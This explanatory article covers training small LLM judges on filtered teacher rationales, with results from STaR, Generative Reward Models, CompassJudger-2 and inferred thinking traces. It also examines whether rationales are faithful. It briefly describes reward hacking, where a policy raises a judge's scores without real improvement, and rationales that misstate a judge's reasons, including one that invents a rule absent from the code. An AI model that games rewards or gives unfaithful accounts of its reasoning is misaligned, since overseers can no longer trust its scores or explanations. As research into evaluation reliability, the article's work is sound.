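# Training small AI judges on filtered rationales: whether the written reasons are faithful and whether they help

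## What a judge's rationale is and how a model is trained to write one

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually the output of another language model. It reads a prompt containing a task, one or more responses and some criteria, then returns a verdict. The verdict may be a score for a single response, a choice between two, or a class such as "safe" or "unsafe". *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats scoring and classifying as one function, from an input x to a judgement y, and comparison as another, from two inputs to a preference. The literature calls the first kind pointwise and the second pairwise. When developers use the verdicts as rewards for training another model, they call the judge a generative reward model.

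Many judges also write a rationale, the reasoning text that accompanies the verdict and normally comes before it. The template prompts in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) have a line for "Reasoning" above the line for "Score". In models that produce "thinking" tokens before they answer, those tokens are the rationale. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write.)

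Rationales and large models both make judging more expensive. According to *SLMJury* (2026), judging N responses with a commercial model costs N(αB<sub>in</sub> + βB), where B<sub>in</sub> is the length of the prompt, B is the number of tokens the judge may write, and α and β are the prices per token read and written. A smaller model lowers the prices, and leaving out the rationale reduces B to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues timed their judge, which has 8 billion parameters (trained weights), on 1,000 items using one graphics card. It took 16 minutes 52 seconds when it wrote its reasoning and 1 minute 19 seconds when it gave only the decision.

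The payments company PayPal cut costs by using a smaller judge and omitting the written reasoning. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that sorted transcripts of coding sessions by reasoning about each in prose, at about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions. A judge with 4 billion parameters that returns only a verdict did the same job for about $0.06, and it agreed with the frontier judge's labels on 68 to 91 per cent of held-out sessions, depending on the question. PayPal also made the switch because the transcripts contained source code that could not leave the company.

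Speed matters most where a judge runs constantly. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) consider software agents whose every step must pass a judge before the next one starts. Training loops need even more judgments, since a model in training may produce many responses and each one needs a score. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), replacing a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight 400-million-parameter judges cut a training run from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus a one-off 24 hours to train the small judges. The trained model's average accuracy on familiar test sets fell from 86.3 to 85.8.

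In an invented example, the prompt tells the judge to compare two responses to a question, explain its analysis and finish with a single letter. The question is "Which planet has the shortest year?" Response A is "Mercury, at about 88 Earth days." Response B is "Venus, which goes round the Sun in about 225 days, well ahead of the Earth." The judge then writes its rationale: "The question asks for the planet with the shortest orbit. Mercury takes about 88 days and Venus about 225, so Response B names the wrong planet. Its comparison with the Earth is true but does not help." It ends with the verdict, "A", which is the only part that most downstream software will read.

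Real rationales are less direct. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes one in which the judge first criticizes the answer "Dolphin and shark." for lacking depth, then criticizes the other answer for naming three sea animals when the user wanted two, and finally chooses the first.

### Three things to train on

To make a small judge, a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model, adjusting its weights so that it gives higher probability to a set of target texts. These texts can take several forms. Here, x is the whole prompt, including the responses, r is the rationale, and v is the verdict.

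The simplest training target is the verdict alone. Label-only training needs just labelled examples and minimises the negative sum of log p(v | x) over them. The trained judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning.

A second target puts a rationale in front of the verdict. Human-written rationales are expensive, so the text usually comes from a teacher, a model that supplies rationales for the training set, and the model that learns from them is the student. Fine-tuning the student to reproduce both the teacher's reasoning and its verdict is rationale distillation. The roles can overlap. Zangooei and colleagues trained on the student's own rationales wherever these reached the correct verdict, and turned to a teacher only for items on which the student never got there. Whatever the source of the text, the loss is

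$$L = -\sum_i \log p(r_i, v_i \mid x_i) = -\sum_i \left[\log p(r_i \mid x_i) + \log p(v_i \mid x_i, r_i)\right].$$

Each of the two logarithms on the right is a sum with one term per token. If a 300-token rationale is followed by a one-letter verdict, the rationale supplies 300 of the 301 terms, so a student can lower its loss considerably by learning the teacher's phrasing without changing its verdicts. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), on models that reason about images, warns that the loss on the reasoning can outweigh the loss from a wrong answer. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) addresses this imbalance by averaging the loss separately over the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens, and giving each average half the weight.

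Counting loss terms slightly exaggerates the imbalance, because a fluent model already predicts most words of a rationale well, so their terms are close to zero. But the verdict term can be close to zero too. Once the rationale contains "Response B names the wrong planet", the verdict "A" is easy to predict. The student must then learn to judge from the few tokens that determine which response the rationale favors, and a plain token average gives those tokens the same weight as commas.

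The third target uses the rationale only during training. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the student to produce the label when the input had one prefix and the rationale when it had another. The loss was the label loss plus a weighted rationale loss. After training, the developer uses only the label prefix, so the judge is as fast as one trained without rationales. Learning to write rationales is meant to improve the weights that both tasks share.

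Hsieh and colleagues compared all three targets on a 220-million-parameter model. They tested it on two sets of problems about whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI and ANLI), a set of commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and a set of arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training target | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
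| Label only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale, then label | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Treating the rationale as a separate task scored highest on all four datasets, but the margin was wide only on ANLI. Writing the rationale first made almost no difference on three datasets and lowered the score by most of a point on the fourth. None of these datasets tests judging, and the model was tiny by present standards, so the table is better evidence that the choice of target matters than that one target is best. The separate-task design is still in use. The recipe that Weng and colleagues applied to their open decision models includes a rationale loss with weight 0.3 but does not require the rationale after training. They did not test the recipe without that loss, so its contribution is unknown.

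### How a rationale can carry a verdict, or sit idle

For a judge that writes first and decides afterwards, the probability of a verdict is a sum over every rationale it might have written:

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r).$$

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to describe a model that samples a rationale and then an answer. The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular rationale, and the second is the probability of the verdict given that rationale.

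Suppose the judge writes one of only two rationales on the planet question. With probability 0.8 it writes that Response B names the wrong planet, and with probability 0.2 that Response B is more informative. Suppose also that it picks A 95 per cent of the time after the first rationale and 10 per cent of the time after the second. The overall probability of A is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.78. In this example the verdict depends on the rationale, since the other rationale would very likely have led to the other verdict.

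Now suppose a second judge writes the same two rationales just as often but picks A 78 per cent of the time after either one, so its overall probability of picking A is again 0.78. Its rationales are idle, meaning that they do not affect the verdict. The two judges are equally accurate, and no one can tell them apart from their verdicts alone. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to change the rationale while holding the prompt fixed and see whether the verdict changes.

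A rationale may determine the verdict and still omit what caused it, because the prompt influences which rationale the judge writes. If the judge tends to find fault with whichever response comes second, the order of the responses determines the rationale, which then determines the verdict without mentioning order. The sum does not describe how a judge trained on separate tasks works in use, because that judge gives its verdict without first writing a rationale. If a user asks for one, the judge writes it separately, and only the prompt and the shared weights connect it to the verdict.

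### Accurate, plausible, sound, faithful

People who praise a judge's reasoning may mean any of four things. A verdict is accurate if it matches the right answer, or at least the recorded label. A rationale is plausible if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is true or influenced the verdict. It is sound if its reasons are true and support the verdict, and faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict.

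The planet question shows that a rationale can be plausible, sound or faithful without being either of the other two. A judge that always prefers the first response will pick A, which is correct, whatever rationale it writes beforehand. It might write, "Response B has confused Venus with Mars, whose year lasts 225 days." Many readers would find this convincing, but a year on Mars lasts about 687 days and the judge never used the point, so the rationale is only plausible. It might write, "Smaller semi-major axis, hence A by Kepler's third law." This is true and settles the question, but it will not convince a reader who doesn't know astronomy and it had no influence on the choice, so it is only sound. Or it might write, "Response A came first." This reports the cause exactly, but it persuades nobody and gives no ground for preferring A, so it is only faithful.

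Each property needs its own check. Labels are enough to check accuracy, apart from errors in the labels. Readers can report whether a rationale convinces them, but checking soundness takes someone who knows the subject, and checking faithfulness takes an experiment on the judge. It is easy to substitute one check for another. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for commonsense questions by how well they justified the answer, and the workers were 74 per cent more likely to prefer the model's rationales to human-written ones. The researchers rightly did not conclude that the model reasoned at a human level, since such a preference measures plausibility. They also found circular rationales among the model's correct answers, which asserted that the chosen option had the required property without explaining why. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and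 Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) describes both flawed logic that ends in a right answer and wrong answers whose reasoning seems fine.

### Where the methods came from

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is the older of the two methods behind most of this work. Zelikman and colleagues began with a model of 6 billion parameters and about ten worked examples. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle, using the improved model to write the next rationales. When the model missed a question, they showed it the answer and had it write a rationale leading there. They then removed the hint from the training text, so that the model appeared to have reached the answer unaided. On CommonsenseQA, the resulting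 model answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly, against 60.0 for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. Writing the rationale first helped far more here than in the results Hsieh and colleagues reported a year later on a dataset also called CommonsenseQA, but the models differed in size by a factor of nearly thirty and the rationales came from different sources.

In STaR, a model learns from rationales it wrote itself. Distilling Step-by-Step, by Hsieh and colleagues, instead used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write rationales for training smaller models, with as few as 220 million. In 2024, Mahan and colleagues applied the STaR loop to judging, with the preferred response in place of the correct answer. As in STaR, they kept only the rationales that reached the recorded label, a practice known as rejection sampling.

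Zelikman and colleagues also pointed out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning, in which a model samples outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the higher-reward outputs more likely. A judge's verdict can serve as the reward for training a policy, the model a developer wants to improve. The policy may then learn reward hacking, which means raising the judge's scores without getting better by the standard the judge stands in for. Reinforcement learning can also train the judge itself, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This outcome-only scheme does not separately reward or penalize the rationale. It also needs no annotated reasoning, as Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note of reinforcement learning generally in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*.

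## Keeping only rationales that reach the right verdict: CompassJudger-2 and its forerunners

A model that writes thousands of rationales will write some bad ones, and a student that imitates all of them learns to give wrong verdicts. Paying experts to read every rationale would defeat the purpose of generating them by machine. Rejection sampling instead uses the labels already in preference datasets, which record which response won, and keeps only the rationales whose verdicts match. Because it checks only the verdict, it keeps even a rationale with terrible reasoning if the verdict is right.

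### Generative Reward Models

Mahan and colleagues applied STaR to judging in October 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 response pairs about following general instructions. They tested the trained judges on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety comparisons from outside the training data. Judges that wrote rationales judged each item 32 times, and the majority verdict counted.

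One judge learned from the labels alone. Another, STaR-SFT, learned from those of the model's own rationales whose verdicts matched the label. A third, STaR-DPO, also used the rationales whose verdicts did not match. For each item, the researchers paired a matching rationale with a non-matching one and applied direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that raises the probability of the first relative to the second. The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts. The paper gives two different RewardBench scores for the untrained model.

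| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Untrained, with rationale | 67.8 | 75.2 or 77.8 |
| Trained on labels only | about 73–74 | 78.9 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 |

STaR-SFT, which trains the model to imitate the filtered rationales, did about as well as the untrained model. The untrained model had already gained 15 points on UltraFeedback by writing a rationale before its verdict. STaR-DPO learns from bad rationales as well as good ones. Label-only training matched it on familiar data but scored three points lower on RewardBench, where the data was unfamiliar. So the best evidence for rationales in this experiment is STaR-DPO's lead on unfamiliar data.

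The gap was wider when Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. STaR-DPO reached 90.2 per cent on held-out pairs, against 68.8 for the untrained model and about 94 for conventional reward models, which output only a number. The order changed on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where STaR-DPO scored 87.2 per cent, the untrained model 76.6 and the label-only judge 70.8. Label-only training had therefore made the model worse at judging unfamiliar reasoning problems. On the rest of RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 75.0 per cent, below the untrained model's 78.0.

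Even among rationales that reached the right verdict, the source mattered. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's rationales scored 62.6 per cent on UltraFeedback and 70.5 on RewardBench, worse than the untrained model on both. A judge trained on rationales from the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better at first, scoring 70.5 and 77.1 per cent, but after two more rounds of training on its own filtered rationales, its RewardBench score fell to 63.4. Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the texts a judge learns from and the texts it writes itself.

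### What the filter selects

Let y be the recorded label and v(r) the verdict in which a rationale r ends. The model writes r with probability p(r | x), and the filter keeps it if v(r) = y. The survivors therefore follow the distribution

$$q(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[v(r)=y]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[v(r)=y],$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the verdict matches and 0 if it does not. Z(x) is the chance that a single sample passes, which is simply the model's accuracy on that item. This is Bayes' rule: q describes the rationales the model writes, given that the verdict came out right.

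The filter multiplies the probability of every passing rationale by the same constant, so their relative proportions don't change. If circular arguments for the right verdict were three times as common as careful ones before filtering, they still are afterwards.

When the same rationale can end in either verdict, p(y | x, r) replaces the indicator. Filtering on the verdict then improves the rationales only to the extent that the verdict depends on them. Both judges of the planet question wrote the sound rationale 80 per cent of the time. Among the first judge's samples that end in A, the sound rationale makes up (0.8 × 0.95)/0.78, or 97 per cent. The second judge's verdict did not depend on its rationale, so the sound one still makes up only 80 per cent of its samples that end in A.

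The same formula connects the filter to outcome-only reinforcement learning, in which a judge with weights θ has an expected reward of Z(x) on an item. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises expected reward fastest, is

$$\nabla_\theta Z(x) = \sum_r \mathbf{1}[v(r)=y]\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(r \mid x) = Z(x)\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

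The expectation on the right is the update from fine-tuning on the surviving rationales. For a single item, the two methods therefore push the weights in the same direction and differ only by the factor Z(x). If every item contributes the same number of survivors, an item that the model gets right one time in ten has ten times the weight it would have under the policy gradient. If the developer keeps every survivor, easy items contribute more of them, so the two weightings agree.

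This equivalence is exact only while the samples come from the model in training, so it stops being exact after the first update, and it never holds when a separate teacher writes the rationales. A sample with reward 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the judge gets no direct signal about which reasoning to avoid. This may be why adding the rejected rationales helped STaR-DPO so much.

### CompassJudger-2, step by step

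In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open models from Alibaba. The teacher was the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family.

The researchers began with a prompt for what they call critical thinking. They used it to have the teacher work out what the user wants, list the strengths and then the weaknesses of both responses, reason from that analysis, and end with a prediction. For public datasets that had preference labels but no explanations, they had the teacher write eight such judgments per item and kept those whose prediction matched the label.

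The researchers applied the same test to other material. Where older datasets came with explanations by outdated models such as ChatGPT, the teacher wrote new ones, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the human label. The teacher also marked models' answers to exam and arithmetic questions, and the researchers kept the judgments that matched the answer key. The training set also included general instruction data and comparisons of writing style.

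The student then learned to reproduce the surviving texts, with an extra loss on the verdict token. Written for N items with M survivors each, the combined loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\log p(r_{ij} \mid x_i) + \log p(y_i \mid x_i, r_{ij}) + \log p(y_i \mid x_i, r_{ij})\Big].$$

The first two terms are ordinary rationale distillation. Zhang and colleagues call the third term the policy gradient loss, but in this form it only counts the verdict token twice, which is a small correction when the rationale has hundreds of tokens.

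The derivation of the third term is also questionable. It starts from the full policy gradient and drops the rationale's tokens on the grounds that the reward depends only on the verdict token. But the rationale influences the verdict, so its tokens belong in the gradient too. In practice the omission does little harm, because the distillation loss on the surviving rationales covers those tokens.

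The final version replaces the verdict's part of the loss with a margin loss,

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log p(y \mid x, r) + \log p(y^- \mid x, r)\big),$$

where y⁻ is a wrong verdict and γ is 10. The loss reaches zero only when the right verdict is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as probable as the wrong one. The student thus learns to be nearly certain of the verdict after every surviving rationale, including one that reached the right letter by accident.

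Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on four benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the judge must pick the factually correct answer, and some RMB items require it to choose the best of several responses. RewardBench is the benchmark Mahan's group used. Zhang and colleagues built the fourth, JudgerBenchV2, and treated the majority opinion of three large language models as correct, so a high score on it means agreement with those models.

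| Model | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 57.14 | 23.23 | 69.03 | 79.69 | 57.27 |
| 7B without the extra loss | 60.20 | 61.77 | 68.13 | 89.50 | 69.90 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 60.52 | 63.06 | 73.90 | 90.96 | 72.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B before training | 62.97 | 59.84 | 74.99 | 85.61 | 70.85 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 62.21 | 65.48 | 72.98 | 92.62 | 73.32 |

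The small judge scores slightly higher on average than Qwen3-235B-A22B, a general model with more than thirty times as many parameters, which averages 71.91. It also scores about ten points higher than the best earlier 7-billion-parameter judge in the comparison.

JudgeBench accounts for about three quarters of the gain from the first row to the second. The untrained model scored 23 per cent there, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two responses. Such a low score suggests unusable output, or a scoring rule that penalizes verdicts that change with the order of the responses. Training may have fixed that problem more than it improved the model's judgement. The 32-billion-parameter model, which had no such weakness, gained 2.5 points on average, and its scores fell on two of the four benchmarks.

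Only the margin version of the extra loss raised the average score by much. The average was 69.90 without the extra loss, 69.53 with a DPO-style loss, 69.97 with a loss that rescales the verdict probabilities, and 72.11 with the margin loss. About two thirds of the margin loss's gain came from higher scores on RMB.

No experiment in the paper isolates the filter's effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge without the rejection-sampled data and report a significant decline, mainly on RMB. But this also removed the labelled items, and a judge trained on fewer items would probably do worse however the rationales were selected. A clean test would train judges on the same items with filtered rationales, unfiltered rationales, or labels alone.

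There is some evidence that the judge's written analysis has value beyond the verdict. Zhang and colleagues gave CompassJudger-2's critiques to three small language models, which then revised their own answers. The average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 35.4 to 38.5 for a Llama model, from 50.3 to 52.3 for a Qwen model and from 58.6 to 59.5 for InternLM3. Critiques from RISE, a rival judge of the same size, lowered the score in two of the three cases. CompassJudger-2's critiques must have contained something usable, but the comparison does not show that filtering made them useful, because RISE also differs in its data and training method.

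### How many survivors are merely lucky

Most judging tasks offer only two possible verdicts, so an unsound rationale has a good chance of ending in the right one. Suppose a share s of the samples is sound. Let a be the chance that a sound rationale reaches the recorded verdict, and g the chance that an unsound one does. Then the unsound share of the survivors is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s\,a + (1-s)\,g}.$$

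Setting a to 0.95 allows for slips and for true reasons that happened to favor the wrong response. Setting g to 0.5 assumes that an unsound rationale does no better than chance on a two-way choice. If 60 per cent of the samples are sound, the unsound share of those that pass the filter is 0.20/0.77, or 26 per cent. On a harder item, where only 10 per cent are sound, the unsound share is 0.45/0.545, or 83 per cent, compared with 90 per cent before filtering. The filter therefore barely helps on the item where it is most needed.

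Checking the verdict is a better test of a rationale when the verdict is harder to guess. On a ten-point scale, a random guess matches the label 10 per cent of the time.

| Unsound before filtering | Unsound after, two-way choice | Unsound after, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 83% | 49% |

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by a/g, which is 1.9 on the two-way choice and 9.5 on the ten-point scale. The second figure is optimistic because careful raters often differ by a point. If sound rationales matched the exact score only 40 per cent of the time, the 49 per cent in the table would become 69.

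Sampling more rationales does not fix this. For a given item, the expected share of unsound rationales stays the same however many the teacher writes, but extra attempts let in items that the teacher cannot really judge. If the teacher guesses at random between two verdicts, at least one of eight rationales passes the filter 99.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of two passes 75 per cent of the time. With random guesses on the ten-point scale, at least one of eight passes 57 per cent of the time.

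Unsound rationales may also reach the right verdict more often than a coin flip would. A model can identify the better response but give bad reasons for choosing it, or it can follow a crude preference that the human raters share, such as one for longer responses. In either case, g is above 0.5 and the filter removes even fewer unsound rationales.

### What reviewers found in correct answers

The closest measurement of lucky passes comes from mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B attempt each problem up to eight times and accepted any solution whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three mathematicians with doctorates then examined 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from.

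The mathematicians rejected 28 per cent of the accepted solutions where two attempts had been enough, 35 per cent where it took three or four, and 49 per cent where it took five to eight. With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28 to 35 could be chance, but the rise from 28 to 49 is too large to be chance. Some rejections may be due to a faulty reference answer rather than a flawed argument. One problem asked for two quantities, but its reference answer gave only one. Two accepted solutions to that problem, by a Llama model, contained long stretches of gibberish but ended in the expected 2.414.

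Guessing rarely produces the right answer to an open-ended mathematics problem, so most of these flawed solutions must have reached it in some other way, such as through errors that cancel out or a half-remembered answer. A judge choosing between two verdicts can reach the right one in these ways too, but it can also easily guess correctly.

Language models missed many of the flaws. Rao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 1,000 accepted solutions from each group and told it to fail any lucky guess. It rejected 6.7, 9.5 and 12.6 per cent, far fewer than the mathematicians did. The same model was the teacher for CompassJudger-2, so it is doubtful that the teacher could have removed the flaws from its own rationales.

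Rao and colleagues explain the trend with the same Bayes calculation as above, but assume that every sound solution passes. If a problem's first accepted solution comes on the Nth attempt, its observed pass rate is 1/N. The lower that rate, the more likely the solution was accepted by luck.

Lucky passes seem to have done limited damage to accuracy, however. The researchers trained models with DPO on accepted and rejected solutions. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from two attempts per problem to sixteen tripled the number of training pairs and lowered average accuracy from 21.7 to 20.7 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, the same change in attempts raised accuracy from 56.7 to 57.8 per cent. When they held the training set at 5,000 pairs, Llama scored between 21.3 and 21.4 per cent regardless of the number of attempts. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss that many of the rationales were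 unsound.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows the same gap between verdicts and reasoning in judges. The researchers asked weaker models to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic problem was correct. In some runs the judge also read a critic's opinion. The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' reasoning and mark whether each judge had done any checking of its own, for example by tracing the code or building a counterexample.

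In three of the five pairs of models, between 78 and 100 per cent of the correct verdicts relied on such checking. But when gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was the judge, the share depended on whether there was a critic. Without one, 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts involved checking, and with one, only 16 to 31 per cent did. Its score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

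These percentages are rough because the reviewers' sample covered only about 80 coding questions and no human checked the single reviewing model's ratings. A reason the judge didn't check may still be true, since a judge that repeats a competent critic will often be right. But all of these verdicts match the label, so a filter on verdicts would keep the unchecked reasons along with the rest.

Elasky and colleagues also describe a particularly bad case of such reasoning. A critic had correctly objected that a program fails when its input is zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program handled zero through a special rule, although the code contains no such rule. The verdict was wrong, so a filter would have removed the rationale. If the program had been correct for some other reason, the filter would have kept the rationale despite the invented rule.

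### Wrong labels and missing items

The examples so far assume that the label is right. When it is wrong, the filter favours unsound rationales. Suppose the label is flipped on the two-way item where 60 per cent of the samples are sound. Sound rationales now pass 5 per cent of the time and unsound ones still pass half the time, so 87 per cent of the survivors are unsound. With eight samples, at least one rationale survives 88 per cent of the time. Preference data are prone to wrong labels because people disagree about which response is better. Mahan and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 80 per cent for agreement between experts.

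Rao and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by replacing the reference answer with "0" for 20 per cent of their problems. With sixteen attempts, the model produced a solution ending in the false answer 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent with two attempts. Yet after four rounds of training, the sixteen-attempt model was more accurate, at 19.1 per cent against 12.7 per cent for the two-attempt model. Rao and colleagues attribute the two-attempt model's collapse to a shortage of training pairs, since two attempts yielded only about a quarter as many as sixteen.

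An item drops out of the training set when none of its sampled rationales reaches the recorded verdict. If a teacher reaches that verdict only 5 per cent of the time, eight samples all fail with probability 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or 66 per cent. The filter therefore tends to remove items on which the teacher is confidently wrong, and a student that never sees them cannot learn to correct the teacher's mistakes. Items on which the teacher guesses almost always stay in. The filter also removes many mislabelled items, because a good teacher rarely reaches a wrong recorded verdict. If the teacher gives the true verdict 97 per cent of the time, the filter removes an item with a flipped label with probability 78 per cent. But a developer cannot tell from the failures alone whether an item is hard or mislabelled.

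For missing items, STaR showed the model the answer and asked for a rationale leading to it. Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on rationales written with the label in view. It matched STaR-DPO on held-out pairs but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. A model that knows the required verdict can always argue for it, but that ability may not help it judge a new item without being given the answer.

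In mathematics, Rao and colleagues got better results by showing the model its own failed attempt together with the answer. They then removed the final answer from the corrected solution and checked whether the model reached it again from the remaining steps. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 17.9 per cent accuracy before training, 22.2 after training with this method, and 21.0 when the check was left out. Showing the model the answer without its failed attempt gave 18.0 per cent.

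A developer could apply the same check to a judge by removing the verdict from a rationale and testing whether a model that reads the remaining text chooses the recorded response. This would catch rationales whose reasons do not lead to their verdict. It would miss the invented rule about zero, because that rule did support its verdict, so the developer would still need a second filter on quoted evidence or a reward for the reasons as well as the verdict.

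## Giving human ratings the reasons they lack: inferred thinking traces and other teacher rationales

Most rating datasets record only a score, such as 2 out of 5 for how engaging a story is, and not the rater's reasons. Writing reasons takes a rater much longer than picking a number, and most annotation software has no place for them. To train a judge on rationales, a developer therefore needs a model to supply reasons for the human scores. The developer can have the model rate each item without seeing the human score and keep the attempts that match it, or show the model the score and ask for a justification.

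### Sampling until the model agrees with the raters

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind CompassJudger-2) gave a reasoning model each item and the codebook, which contained the human raters' instructions and scale, but not the human score. The model wrote 16 rationales per item, each ending in a score. The researchers kept the first rationale whose score matched the human one and called it an inferred thinking trace. This trace is a single draw from the filtered distribution q(r | x, y), so every item that gets a rationale counts once, however rarely the model agreed with the raters.

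Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure with two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, because both show their full thinking text. They settled on 16 samples as a compromise between cost and the share of items with at least one match. A high share would be weak evidence that a teacher understands the ratings, because a model picking scores at random from a five-point scale would match at least once in 16 samples on 97 per cent of items. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may still fail where the model and the raters disagree widely.

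The ratings came from five public datasets and covered eight tasks. Crowdworkers had rated machine-written stories for complexity and engagement, and expert graders had given student essays an overall score. Experts had rated news summaries for consistency with the article and for fluency. Professional translators had scored translations from Chinese into English, and trained raters had scored chatbot responses for correctness and helpfulness. Where a dataset listed each rater's score, the researchers dropped items whose scores had a standard deviation above 1 and used the median score for the rest. This left only 6,934 of 19,950 translations, so the results apply to items on which people more or less agreed.

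The students were two open models with 8 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. Their main measure was Kendall's τ, which is the share of item pairs that the judge and the humans rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The table gives τ for the Qwen student.

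| Task | Before training | Labels only | R1 rationales | gpt-oss rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 | 0.460 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.179 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 | 0.240 |
| Summary consistency | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.276 | 0.243 |
| Summary fluency | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.319 | 0.306 |
| Translation | 0.171 | 0.217 | 0.260 | 0.256 |
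| Response correctness | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 | 0.263 |
| Response helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 | 0.295 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 | 0.280 |

Training with R1's rationales beat label-only training on seven of the eight tasks, and label-only training slightly lowered the average. The Llama student improved from 0.151 to 0.216 on average with R1's rationales, but it did not improve on either story task.

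The untrained Qwen student did poorly, with a mean squared error of 2.193. A judge that always answered 3 would have an error of 2.0 if people's ratings were spread evenly over a five-point scale. Training on R1's rationales reduced the student's error to 1.752, while training on labels alone raised it to 2.348.

Lower error did not always come with better ranking. On story engagement, the error fell from 1.939 to 1.364, but τ also fell, from 0.275 to 0.048. The student had learned roughly which scores people give, but it could hardly tell a more engaging story from a less engaging one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they had too little good data for this task. On summary consistency, the ranking improved but the error rose from 2.904 to 3.476.

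The table's comparison with label-only training is confounded. Zhang and colleagues describe training the label-only judge on ratings from all the tasks, apparently pooled, whereas each rationale-trained judge specialised in one. The label-only judge also had to answer without reasoning first, although its base model had learned to reason before answering, and they attribute its weak results to this. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the rationale-trained judges gained from learning from the rationales and how much from writing one before each score.

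### Rewriting the raters' instructions

Developers cannot fine-tune a model they reach only through a company's interface, but they can change its prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the same rationales to rewrite the codebooks, many of which were vague. For example, the original scale for story complexity distinguished a "somewhat simple" story from one with "some complexity", with little guidance on how to tell them apart.

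To write new instructions, the researchers took ten rationales for each score and had a language model turn their common steps into a procedure. To write a new scale, they took 50 rationales per score and extracted short criticisms from each, such as an incoherent plot. They grouped similar criticisms, picked the most typical in each group, and had a model use these to describe each score. In the new codebook, a story earns a 2 for complexity if its few elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

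Across Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, average agreement with humans rose from a τ of 0.316 with the original codebooks to 0.361 with new ones based on R1's rationales and 0.341 with new ones based on gpt-oss-120b's. Even with the original codebooks, these large models agreed with people more than the fine-tuned small judges did.

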